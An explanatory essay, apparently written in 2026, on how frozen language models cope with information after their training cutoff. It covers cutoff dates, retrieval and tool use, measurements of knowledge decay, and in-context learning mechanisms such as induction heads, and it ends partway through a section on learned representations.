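# Can a frozen language model be useful on knowledge far outside its training data?

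## What is a frozen model, and how can new information reach it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A developer trains the model on an enormous collection of writing. When training ends, the model is frozen, meaning that nothing users type changes it. New election results, software releases, slang and scientific papers continue to appear after that. Whether a frozen model can do useful work on this later material depends partly on how the material reaches the model and partly on how different it is from anything in the training data.

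### Weights, and why they stop changing

In a frozen language model, the weights stay fixed. These are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how the program turns input text into output text. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it converts the tokens so far into lists of numbers, then combines those lists with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

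The weights begin as random numbers, so an untrained model produces gibberish. Training corrects them. The program guesses the next token in a real passage, a quantity called the loss (L) measures how badly the guess missed, and each weight w moves slightly in whichever direction would have made the miss smaller:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The last term is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is a small step size. After this update has run over trillions of tokens, the weights hold grammar, facts and habits of reasoning, all mixed together. The capital of Peru has no separate entry, so a developer can't add last week's news the way an encyclopaedia editor adds a paragraph.

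Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, explains on its Transparency Hub that it pretrains a model on large and varied datasets, then post-trains it to be a useful assistant with the intended values. Both stages change the weights. Once the model is in use, the update rule above no longer runs, and the output depends only on the fixed weights and the text the model is given. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights alone, with nothing supplied in the prompt.

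Expense and forgetting are two reasons not to keep training a model a little every night. Pretraining occupies a very large cluster of chips for weeks or months. Forgetting happens because training lowers the loss only on the text the developer feeds in. A month of news contains very little organic chemistry or Finnish, so training on it does little to preserve those abilities, and the weights that supported them drift. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The obvious remedy is to mix in plenty of the old data, which brings back much of the expense.

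Changing a model's weights also means testing it again, because the result is to some extent a new model, and developers test new models at length. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 to look for misleading behaviour and 1,350 pairs of requests to look for political bias, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. Repeating all of this after every nightly update would be impractical.

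So developers change weights in batches and give each batch a new name. Customers often can't change them at all. For example, OpenAI offers no fine-tuning (extra training on a customer's own data) for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the model's entry in the software directory TrustList.

### Cutoff dates of current models

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for all four current Claude models, including Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September and recommends for most work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reference page lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and the model's rollout began on September 3 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*). GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System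 Card* (2026). TrustList gives its cutoff as May 18.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | May 18, 2026 | November 17, 2026 |

Google announced and released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*), but according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* entry, the company states no cutoff for it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card gives a cutoff of March 2026 for that earlier model.

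A new model is therefore already out of date when it is released. Opus 5.5 was about three months behind at release, and GPT-6.2 Astra about six. The gap widens for as long as people use the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than June 9, 2027, by which time the model's newest knowledge will be more than sixteen months old.

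A newer model doesn't always have newer knowledge. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists the same January 2026 cutoff for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. Knowledge can also be sparse for the period just before the cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists separate "reliable knowledge" and "training data" cutoffs, although both fall in June 2026 for that model. The distinction makes sense because people keep writing about an event for years, so training data that ends in June includes only the first, limited coverage of what happened in May.

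### The routes in

Because a frozen model's weights are fixed, new information can reach it only as part of the text it is working on. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Claude Fable 5.2, currently Anthropic's most capable public model, has a window of a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which OpenAI allows at most 922,000 for input, leaving the rest for the answer. Windows used to be much smaller (Claude Opus 4.1 had 200,000 tokens), and the growth has changed what developers attempt with a frozen model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, describes a shift in emphasis from learning during training to learning when someone queries the model.

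A shopkeeper might ask whether the city council approved the tram line on Tuesday of last week, and by how many votes.

Suppose first that the model gets only the question. Its weights contain nothing about Tuesday's vote. Anthropic warns that its models may lack information about events after their training cutoffs and may give inaccurate information about them. The good outcome is a reply that it lacks this information. A worse one is an outdated answer, such as that the plan is still out for public consultation, which was true in the spring. The worst is an invented vote count. Developers test for similar errors, though on general knowledge rather than news. Anthropic gave its models factual questions on 41 subjects, with no way to look anything up, and marked each answer right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 got more right than its predecessor but also slightly more wrong, so a model that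 recalls more isn't necessarily better at declining to answer when it would be wrong.

Now the shopkeeper finds the local paper's report and pastes it into the prompt. The report gives the count as 31 to 20, and the model answers correctly. Doing a task from examples or explanations in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. The drawback is that someone has to find the article first, and by then they hardly need the model to read out the number. Pasting is more useful when the document is long and the question requires interpretation, such as what a ninety-page planning report means for deliveries on Mill Street.

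One could paste in the paper's entire archive if it fitted, but long prompts are expensive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so filling the context window costs about $8 for a single question. Follow-up questions on the same text cost far less because the system can reuse its earlier processing.

Retrieval-augmented generation gets around this by finding relevant documents and placing only those in the prompt before the model answers. In a common version, software cuts the archive into passages in advance and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When the shopkeeper asks a question, the software converts that too, finds the handful of passages whose numbers are closest, and inserts them above the question. The model then uses them as it would a pasted article. The new weak point is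 the search. If the archive was last updated a month ago, or if the closest passages all concern a tram vote from 2019, the model gets the wrong pages and has no better source to use.

The model plays no part in that search, but it can direct one through a tool call. It writes a structured request to outside software, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and the result goes into its context. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide, the developer's application runs the tool and returns the result, and the newest models can work on other parts of the task while they wait. For the tram question, the model might request a web search for the council and the date, receive ten headlines, request the full text of one, and then answer. If the first search turns up only the 2019 vote, the model can try again with different words, which is an advantage over a single automatic lookup. Anthropic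 notes that an administrator can switch web search off, in which case the shopkeeper has to go back to pasting in text.

A model that searches, reads the result and decides to search again is working as an agent, meaning that it runs in a loop of choosing actions and seeing their results. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents similarly, and divide language-model agents into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls the tools, tracks progress and runs the loop without human input at each step. Their book also covers harnesses that retrain the model on feedback from its own actions. A frozen model can't be retrained this way, so any information it gathers has to stay in its context or in files outside it.

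Even a million-token window eventually fills up. An agent can hand parts of its task to sub-agents, which are separate model instances with their own context windows. Suppose the shopkeeper now asks what each of the 51 councillors said about the tram line over the past five years, and who changed sides. The lead agent could send one sub-agent per councillor through the minutes and the press. Each would read perhaps several hundred thousand tokens and report back a paragraph, so the lead agent would have 51 paragraphs in its context instead of millions of words. However, it wouldn't see anything the sub-agents left out of their reports.

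OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to divide work among sub-agents running in parallel, but says the model may delegate less often than a developer would like and that messages between agents can contain grammar and spacing errors. Anthropic reports that in its own tests Fable 5.2 coordinated hundreds of sub-agents, sometimes more than a thousand. Anthropic also designed its small Haiku 5.5 model partly for sub-agent work. If a thousand copies of Haiku 5.5 each filled a million-token window, they would read a billion tokens, for around $100 of input at the lowest listed price. That is more text than exists on most subjects, so the amount of new material probably won't be what limits a frozen model.

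### Distance from the training data

The tram question is easy in a way that has nothing to do with search engines. The weights already cover councils, trams, majorities and local newspapers, and only the result is new. Other material asks much more of the weights, and it helps to arrange the cases as a ladder:

1. New facts in familiar terms. Tuesday's vote belongs here, as do a change of prime minister or a new price list. One sentence of supplied text is enough.
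2. New words and concepts. A slang term, a newly identified disease, or a type of financial contract that didn't exist at the cutoff. The model needs an explanation as well as a fact, and the explanation uses words it has met many times.
3. New technical systems. A programming language released after the cutoff has dozens or hundreds of rules that interact. The model has to apply them together, and getting one wrong can make the whole program fail.
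4. Unseen languages, meaning languages with virtually no text in the training data. Here the model might get a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and has to work in a medium where it has no practice at all.
5. Whole bodies of knowledge built on unfamiliar foundations. Imagine handing a physicist of 1850 a current paper on quantum field theory. Every term in it rests on other terms, which rest on others again, and a dictionary wouldn't help much.

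Distance here means distance from the training data, not recency. A language that a few villages have spoken for a thousand years can be far from that data, while yesterday's football scores are close to it. The order of the rungs is also rough, since a new programming language that closely resembles Python may well give a model less trouble than one truly odd concept. On higher rungs, the model tends to need the supplied text for more of its understanding, because its weights contribute less.

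### What "obsolete" can mean

People who call an old model obsolete may mean different things. Shallow obsolescence is lacking recent facts that a lookup can supply. Claude Opus 3, with a cutoff of August 2023, has no knowledge of 2025 events in its parameters, but a pasted article can supply any particular missing fact. Deep obsolescence is being unable to do useful work with new material even when given the documents and tools. For example, a model would be deeply obsolete with respect to a new programming language if it couldn't write a correct program in it despite having a complete manual, a working interpreter and plenty of time.

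Being outclassed is a separate problem, in which a newer model does the same work better. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 share a cutoff of June 2026, so neither has fresher facts to draw on. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of programming work, Anthropic reports 49.1% for Fable 5.2 and 32.4% for Fable 5.1. The release of Fable 5.2 did not make Fable 5.1 any worse, and although Fable 5.1's owners may well stop using it, that isn't evidence about whether it could cope with documents from 2030.

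People disagree about deep obsolescence. On one view, training gives a model a general ability to read and reason, so a frozen model will go out of date but stay useful as long as someone keeps supplying documents and tools. On the opposing view, reading depends on concepts that a model can acquire only through training. Each year's documents assume a little more that the model never learned, until the explanations themselves need explaining and no amount of supplied text is enough.

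## How fast does a frozen model fall behind when it has no outside help?

With no documents in the prompt and no tools, a frozen model has only the knowledge stored in its weights. To measure how quickly that knowledge becomes outdated, researchers have models predict text written after their training data ends, or ask them questions tied to specific dates and look for the month when the answers get worse. The results vary widely, mostly because the tests measure different things.

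### Loss on later text

Language models are trained to predict the next token, so the most direct test is to measure how well they predict newer text. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average loss.

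In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two versions of a 287-million-parameter model. One was trained on text up to September 2017, and the other on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. Both then predicted the same unseen articles from those two years. On the largest news collection, the older model had a perplexity of 21.33 against 18.38, which is 16% worse. It was 6% worse on a smaller news collection and 8% worse on scientific abstracts. The gap widened as the time between the end of training and the test month increased.

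The stale model's predictions worsened most on names and numbers. It did badly on politicians whose jobs had changed, and its predictions became outdated faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle articles. On words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", its perplexity was about 110, compared with 22 for all words. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article. The second time, it was 76 if the first appearance was still within the model's memory, because the model could copy the word from there.

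Lazaridou and colleagues trained a model with 60% more parameters. Its predictions were better overall, but they got worse over time at the same rate as the smaller model's. By late 2019, a version of the smaller model trained on more recent data was beating it. This is weak evidence about today's models, which are much larger than both.

How much performance fell also depended on the task. On questions about who held various government posts in 2019, accuracy dropped substantially the earlier a model's training data ended. But when the questions came with a news article containing the answer, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well on 2009 news as one trained through 2009.

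### Excess loss

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran a much finer version of the experiment. They used three large collections of web pages: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024). For every year of each collection, they trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on 8.2 billion tokens, then tested it on the other years.

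Write L(s,t) for the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s. The excess loss is

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

That is how much worse the model does than one trained on the test year itself. Some invented numbers show why the subtraction matters:

| | Loss on 2015 text | Loss on 2021 text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2015 | 3.05 | 3.30 |
| Trained on 2021 | 3.11 | 3.20 |

The 2015 model's loss rises from 3.05 on 2015 text to 3.30 on 2021 text. Most of this increase occurs because the 2021 text is harder to predict, since even the model trained on 2021 text has a loss of 3.20 on it. The 2015 model's excess loss on 2021 text is therefore 3.30 − 3.20 = 0.10. Since e^0.10 is about 1.105, its perplexity is roughly 10% higher than it would be with fresh training data. The 2021 model's excess loss on 2015 text is 3.11 − 3.05 = 0.06.

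In all three collections of real data, excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It was also larger going forwards in time than backwards, as in the invented table. Thomas and colleagues show the sizes only in heat maps and curves, not as numbers, so the 6% to 16% from 2021 remains easier to quote.

They attribute the asymmetry to time running in one direction. One likely mechanism is that people in 2021 still write about 2015. Another is that the collections label each page with the year a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) collected it, and crawlers collect plenty of old pages. So a 2021 model has probably trained on a good deal of text from 2015 or earlier, while a 2015 model can't have trained on anything from 2021.

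Because of old pages, excess loss also probably understates how hard newly written text is to predict. Other changes in the data make it overstate how much of the world a model has missed. In 2017 the crawl behind all three collections expanded, and the number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Documents got longer over the years, and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 the estimated share of AI-written text rose sharply in the two collections that run that late. These changes raise an older model's loss even without any new facts. The test can cover much longer gaps with a vintage model (one trained only on text written before a chosen historical date), and a model that stops at 1930 assigns low probability to many later events.

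### One model, two opposite trends

Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, without tools. On 16,307 questions drawn from news articles published between 2007 and 2020, both did better on the newer articles. A citation test used paragraphs from scientific papers published between 2012 and 2025 with the citations hidden, and the model had to pick the right reference for each gap from a list. On this test, both versions did worse on the newer papers.

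Neither the fall in citation scores nor the rise in news scores comes from running past the end of the training data, because every question in both tests predates February 16, 2026, the knowledge cutoff given on OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page. More likely, the questions themselves changed. For example, the list of candidate references includes every paper the source paper cites, so longer bibliographies would make the citation task harder. A decay rate fitted to the citation scores would suggest that the model was ageing, but the news scores would give a negative rate, so the rate depends on the task.

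A drop in accuracy across the cutoff is also hard to interpret. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models on forecasting questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions. The models could not have memorised the answers, which is the usual explanation for such a pattern. Zhang and Stadie attribute the pattern to recency, meaning that a model legitimately has better information about the period close to its cutoff. They also prove that scores alone can't separate skill, recency and memorised answers, however many questions one asks. This problem applies to any benchmark that plots accuracy against the date of an event, including Daily Oracle, which generates its questions from each day's news.

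One way to tell missing knowledge from harder questions is to give the same questions to a second model with an earlier cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) did this with company earnings. It asked models to recall earnings per share for specific companies and quarters, and counted an answer as correct if it fell within five cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. GPT-5.6 Sol got 87% right for results published before its knowledge began to decline and 31% for results published after it had reached its lowest level. An older model, Qwen2.5-72B, fell by only about 9 points on the same questions, so most of Sol's drop came from missing knowledge. Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from 40% to 30%, but the older model lost almost as much on those questions, so the drop shows almost nothing about Haiku's memory.

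Li and colleagues then gave the models the previous four quarters' accounts and asked for a forecast. Relative to the older model, forecasting errors did not grow significantly for any model, even Sol, which had lost so much recall.

### Why the stated cutoff can mislead

A developer's published cutoff usually marks the newest training data, and much of the rest can be far older. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model learned. They collected monthly snapshots of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month whose versions gave a model the lowest perplexity. The RedPajama models' training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the best match was from mid-2019.

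The mismatch arose because new web crawls contain many outdated copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ by a few spaces or a citation number. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Models trained on a collection called the Pile matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia almost exactly, because the Pile's makers had deliberately included that copy three times. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) reports that the team could check this cause on Olmo because Ai2 publishes all of that model's training data. With a closed model, they could only measure the mismatch.

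Other tests suggest that a single model can have several cutoffs. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about news events that nobody could have answered reliably before the events happened, and had a model grade the answers from 0 to 2. They then used a statistical method to find the dates when the average score changed abruptly. Anthropic gave January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's scores averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model had one large round of training that ended in early 2023 and lighter updates later.

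That may be right, but at least ten other models, from eight other developers, also show a drop in the last two weeks of February 2023. It seems unlikely that nine companies all finished a main round of training at the same time. The questions may get harder then, or the news text available to all the companies may have changed. The drops just before each model's own cutoff are more convincing, since their dates differ from model to model.

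Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much. The open model gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021 as its cutoff, but its scores dropped in September 2023, and OpenAI's stated cutoff was June 2024. After the drop, it declined to answer only 32% of questions, compared with 95% for Sonnet 4, so it was guessing on most questions about events it had missed.

The most recent measurements come from Li and colleagues, whose benchmark has 200 multiple-choice finance questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fit each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that stays at a high level, slopes down, then stays at a low level, and they record the first month at the low level.

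| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the low level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

The dates match better than the 2024 and 2025 studies suggest they would, but the last column marks the end of each decline. Haiku 5.5's accuracy starts falling in October 2025, eight months before its decline ends, so its cutoff is gradual. The timing also varies by subject. Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 on market prices, June on supply chains and August on economic policy. Google gives Gemini 3.8 Flash a January 2025 limit for some subjects.

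The two OpenAI models did better than their stated dates imply, by about a month for Astra and perhaps longer for Sol, although Li and colleagues could only place Sol's date between March and June. OpenAI may have added some later data after pretraining. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, reports that some vendors give separate dates for pretraining and post-training data. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, pretraining data ends in September 2025 and post-training data in May 2026. Late data doesn't always produce usable knowledge, though. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on data up to July 2025 but lists its reliable knowledge as ending in February 2025.

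A model can give an outdated answer even when its weights contain the newer fact. *ViAdminShift* (2026) covers Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which replaced many old addresses. Most models that had absorbed the reform still gave the old answer to a plain question, but gave the new one when the question named the reform. Twelve of the 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time. There is far more text about the old map, which may be why models default to it. Testing with plain questions would therefore make a model's cutoff look earlier than it is, though a user who types in an old address gets the outdated answer whether or not the model has learned the reform.

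### Quiz questions written after the cutoff

By contrast, accuracy on clues from *Jeopardy!*, the American television quiz, fell surprisingly little on recent clues. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, a model small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card, on 529,939 clues from 41 seasons. It answered 67.0% correctly overall and 65.0% of the 8,950 clues aired from 2025 onwards, after its training. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96% on a random sample of 300 clues and 95% on 300 clues from 2025 onwards. Noever and McKee conclude that the models rely on transferable knowledge and aren't just repeating memorised clues.

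That conclusion seems right for the small model, which did almost as well on clues that didn't exist when it was trained and so can't have been memorised. The Opus result is much weaker evidence. Noever and McKee split the clues at Qwen's cutoff for both models, but Anthropic trained Opus on data up to January 2026, which could have included clues aired during 2025. The sample is also small. The difference between 96% and 95% is three clues out of 300, and a true drop of four points could easily have produced it.

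Neither result shows that a model keeps up with the world, because new clues are usually about old facts. A clue written in 2025 about Napoleon, the periodic table or the capital of Peru tests knowledge that appeared many times in the training data. Noever and McKee themselves say that the knowledge tested is far older than the broadcasts.

The two-point drop could occur even if the small model knew nothing about events after its training cutoff. Suppose it answers 67% of clues about old facts and none about facts newer than its training data. If 3% of the 2025 clues depend on new facts, its overall score is 0.97 × 67%, or 65%. Noever and McKee didn't sort the clues by the age of the fact, so we don't know what share actually depend on new facts. Pęzik and colleagues kept only questions that depended on new events, and Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell almost to zero.

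## How does a model use something that is in its prompt but not in its weights?

Lazaridou and colleagues found that an old model can answer questions about later news when each question comes with the right article, even though its weights haven't changed. The weights must therefore hold some general procedure for using text that works even on text written after training ended. Researchers have worked out parts of this procedure in detail, mostly in networks far smaller than commercial models.

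### Attention

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token in the prompt and update these lists layer by layer. At first, a token's list depends only on the token and its position. The transformer's central operation, attention, then mixes in information from earlier tokens.

To do this, the model multiplies each token's list by three fixed tables of weights, which gives three new lists. The query represents the sort of token that would be relevant at this position. The key represents the sort of token that is already there, and the value is the information available for copying. For the token at position i, the model compares its query q with the key k of each position j up to i, and turns the results into shares:

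a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products, so a well-matched query and key produce a large share. The shares for one token add up to 1, and the token receives the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

The three tables are weights, so they stay the same in a frozen model, but the model recalculates the shares for every prompt. After a report on the shopkeeper's tram vote, the question "how many voted against?" might give most of its share to the token "20". After a report on another vote, the question would give most of its share to a different number, even though the tables are the same. Similarly, a sorting program's code never changes, but the program can sort a list that didn't exist when somebody wrote the code.

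Each layer runs many of these operations side by side, and each one, with its own tables, is an attention head.

### Copying an invented word

Suppose a prompt contains a surname that appears nowhere in the training data: "Dr Zorvane chaired the meeting. Afterwards, reporters questioned Dr Zor". Suppose also that the software splits the name into two tokens, "Zor" and "vane". The next token should be "vane", and the weights can't contain that fact. Two heads in different layers can produce it anyway:

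1. In an earlier layer, one head gives nearly all of each token's share to the token just before it. At the first "vane", this adds the information "preceded by Zor" to that token's list.
2. At the second "Zor", where the prompt ends, a head in a later layer produces a query that matches any position marked "preceded by Zor".
3. The key at the first "vane" matches, so that position gets nearly all of the share.
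4. The head copies the value from there, which raises the probability of "vane" as the next token.

Researchers call this pair of heads an induction circuit and the second one an induction head. Neither head contains anything about Dr Zorvane, so the circuit works for any word that has appeared earlier in the prompt. If "Zor" has appeared four times, followed by "vane" three times and "ick" once, the induction head divides its attention among all four places, and the model predicts "vane" with a probability of about 75% and "ick" with about 25%. This kind of copying probably explains why Lazaridou and colleagues' model predicted newly common words so much better the second time they appeared in an article.

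Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reduced the circuit's formation to two numbers: how strongly the first head attends to the previous token, and how strongly the second head attends to matching positions. Neither helps much without the other, so the loss hardly moves for a long stretch of training. Weak regularities in the data slowly increase both numbers, and the loss drops suddenly once both are large enough.

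### Recognising a task and learning one

A model can't complete a prompt such as "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Peru:" by copying, because Lima isn't in the prompt. The examples only show that the task is to name each country's capital, and the answer comes from the weights. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes earlier work showing that a language model represents such a task internally as a list of numbers, called a task vector.

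Gibson and colleagues found a circuit that builds task vectors in a two-layer transformer. They trained the network on sequences of ten symbols from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random sources where each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it. When the set was small, the network memorised every chain. Given a new sequence, it converted each neighbouring pair of symbols into a list of numbers, averaged those lists, and used the average to look up the right chain in its weights. The researchers then took the average from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another chain. The network's predictions switched to those of the first chain.

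Researchers distinguish task recognition from task learning (*Beyond Prediction*, 2026). In task recognition, the model uses the examples in its prompt to identify a task it can already do, which can work even if the examples lack correct answers. In task learning, the model picks up a link between inputs and outputs that pretraining didn't supply. Naming capitals needs only recognition, but reading the colours and sizes from product codes that a company invented last month needs learning. A frozen model that could only recognise tasks could still use the name of a new prime minister given in its prompt, but it couldn't learn a new programming language that way.

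Real prompts often need both, and the same model may use several methods. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), the source of Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain test, concludes that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms and that general claims about it may not hold across settings.

### The prompt as evidence

A theory that *Beyond Prediction* traces to 2021 treats the prompt as evidence about which task is under way. Write h for a hypothesis about what is producing the text, such as "someone is listing capitals". The probability of the next token y is then

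p(y | prompt) = Σ_h p(h | prompt) · p(y | h, prompt)

where p(h | prompt) is proportional to p(h) · p(prompt | h)

Each hypothesis makes a prediction, and the model averages the predictions, weighting each by how plausible its hypothesis is. The plausibility is the prior p(h), the weight that training gave the hypothesis, multiplied by how well the hypothesis accounts for the prompt. The model's code does not explicitly compute this average. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the network learns the computationally demanding inference rule once, during pretraining, and then reuses an approximation of it. Gibson and colleagues, however, found something close to the average inside their memorising network, where the task vector encoded how probable each stored chain was.

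There could be two hypotheses about the plus sign in a prompt. Under the first, it means ordinary addition, but people mistakenly write an answer that is one too high 1% of the time. Under the second, it means "add, then add one", so the answer is always one too high. Suppose the training data gave the second hypothesis a probability of 0.001 and the first 0.999. If the prompt then shows 2 + 3 = 6, the second hypothesis has a weight of 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, and the first has 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The second hypothesis's probability is now about 9%, and another such example raises it to 91%.

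| Examples in the prompt | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in a billion | Prior of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.00001% | 0 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.001% | 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 9% | 0 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 91% | 0 |

The middle column is encouraging for frozen models. A rule a million times less likely in advance needs only three more examples, because each example multiplies the odds by 100. Real evidence is often much weaker. If each example were only 1.1 times as likely under the new rule, the rule would need 73 examples to overtake ordinary addition from a prior of one in a thousand, and 218 from one in a billion. In the last column, the rule starts with a weight of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. The model would instead settle on whichever of its existing hypotheses fits least badly, possibly with great confidence.

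Whether that last column applies in practice depends on what counts as a hypothesis. If a model holds only a list of tasks it met in training, any task not on the list has a weight of zero. If it can combine familiar parts, such as "add" and "then add one", the list is practically endless, and any new system made of those parts gets some weight. *MatheMagic* (2025), a test built on altered arithmetic rules much like the one here, found that models can learn such rules from examples in the prompt but often fail. Nobody can yet read a large model's prior directly.

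### How varied the training has to be

Experiments on small networks show when training produces a list of the training tasks and when it produces something more general. In one experiment from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), each task is an urn containing balls of several types in fixed proportions. The network sees a series of draws and predicts the next ball. Two strategies work well. The memorising strategy works out which of the training urns the draws came from and predicts from that urn's proportions. The generalising strategy predicts from the counts of the balls drawn so far.

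Suppose a model is trained on two urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 60%, and then draws from a new urn with 90%. After 100 draws, 90 of them red, the memorising strategy identifies this as the 60% urn and keeps predicting 60%, however many more balls are drawn. The generalising strategy adds one imaginary ball of each colour to its count and predicts 91/102, or 89%. On the two training urns, though, memorising is better, because a few draws are enough to tell which urn it is.

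Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks memorised when trained on few tasks and generalised when trained on many. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks generalised first, then switched to memorising as training on the same tasks continued. The researchers attribute this to a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorising fits the training data better but gets more complex with each added task, and networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. A formula based on this trade-off, with three adjustable parameters, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly.

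Gibson and colleagues' networks first changed behaviour when the training set reached about 94 Markov chains. Below that threshold, the network memorised its training chains and did badly on sequences from any others. Above it, an induction circuit formed, and the network could predict sequences from new chains by counting which states followed which. The outcome depended on whether the memorising circuit or the induction circuit developed faster during training. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by including each chain's identity in the input raised it tenfold.

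They estimate, by extrapolation, a second threshold at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, memorising eventually replaces the induction circuit, so extra training removes an ability the network had. Beyond 7,000, the network lacks the capacity to memorise the chains reliably and keeps generalising. These figures are for a two-layer network with ten symbols and don't establish the thresholds for GPT-6 Astra. They do suggest that a frozen model's ability to cope with new material depends partly on the variety of its training data, which a later cutoff date doesn't necessarily improve.

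People may resemble transformers in this respect. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) taught a rule to 530 people and to transformers. People and transformers responded in very similar ways to changes in how diverse and how repetitive the examples were.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested transformers on function fitting, translation and calls to outside software. They did well on new tasks within a type of problem covered in training but did not generalise from one type to another, though training on a wider mixture helped significantly. By contrast, *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (Bao, Lai and Gilpin, 2026) points to large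 scientific models that adapt to physical settings absent from their training, such as turbulence at a different scale.

Developers can also train a model to make better use of new material in its prompt without giving it newer knowledge. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd et al. (2026) trained transformers on problems where the symbols had no fixed meaning, so the network had to work out each symbol's role from the prompt. It learned procedures such as ruling out answers that would contradict the given facts. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) applies a similar idea to a language model. Its method rewrites public documents until a question about them can't be answered from memory, then trains the model on worked answers. Scores rose from 62.6 to 69.8 on a test of long-document understanding and from 47.4 to 63.8 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. Recall of facts fell slightly, from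 20.9 to 18.7 on a quiz called SimpleQA.

### Building a map without being able to use it

A model can extract a structure from its prompt and still fail to apply it. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues placed sixteen unrelated words on a 4-by-4 grid, wandered from square to neighbouring square, and gave a model only the words along the route. The model's internal representations of the words gradually rearranged to reflect the grid, so that neighbouring words had similar representations.

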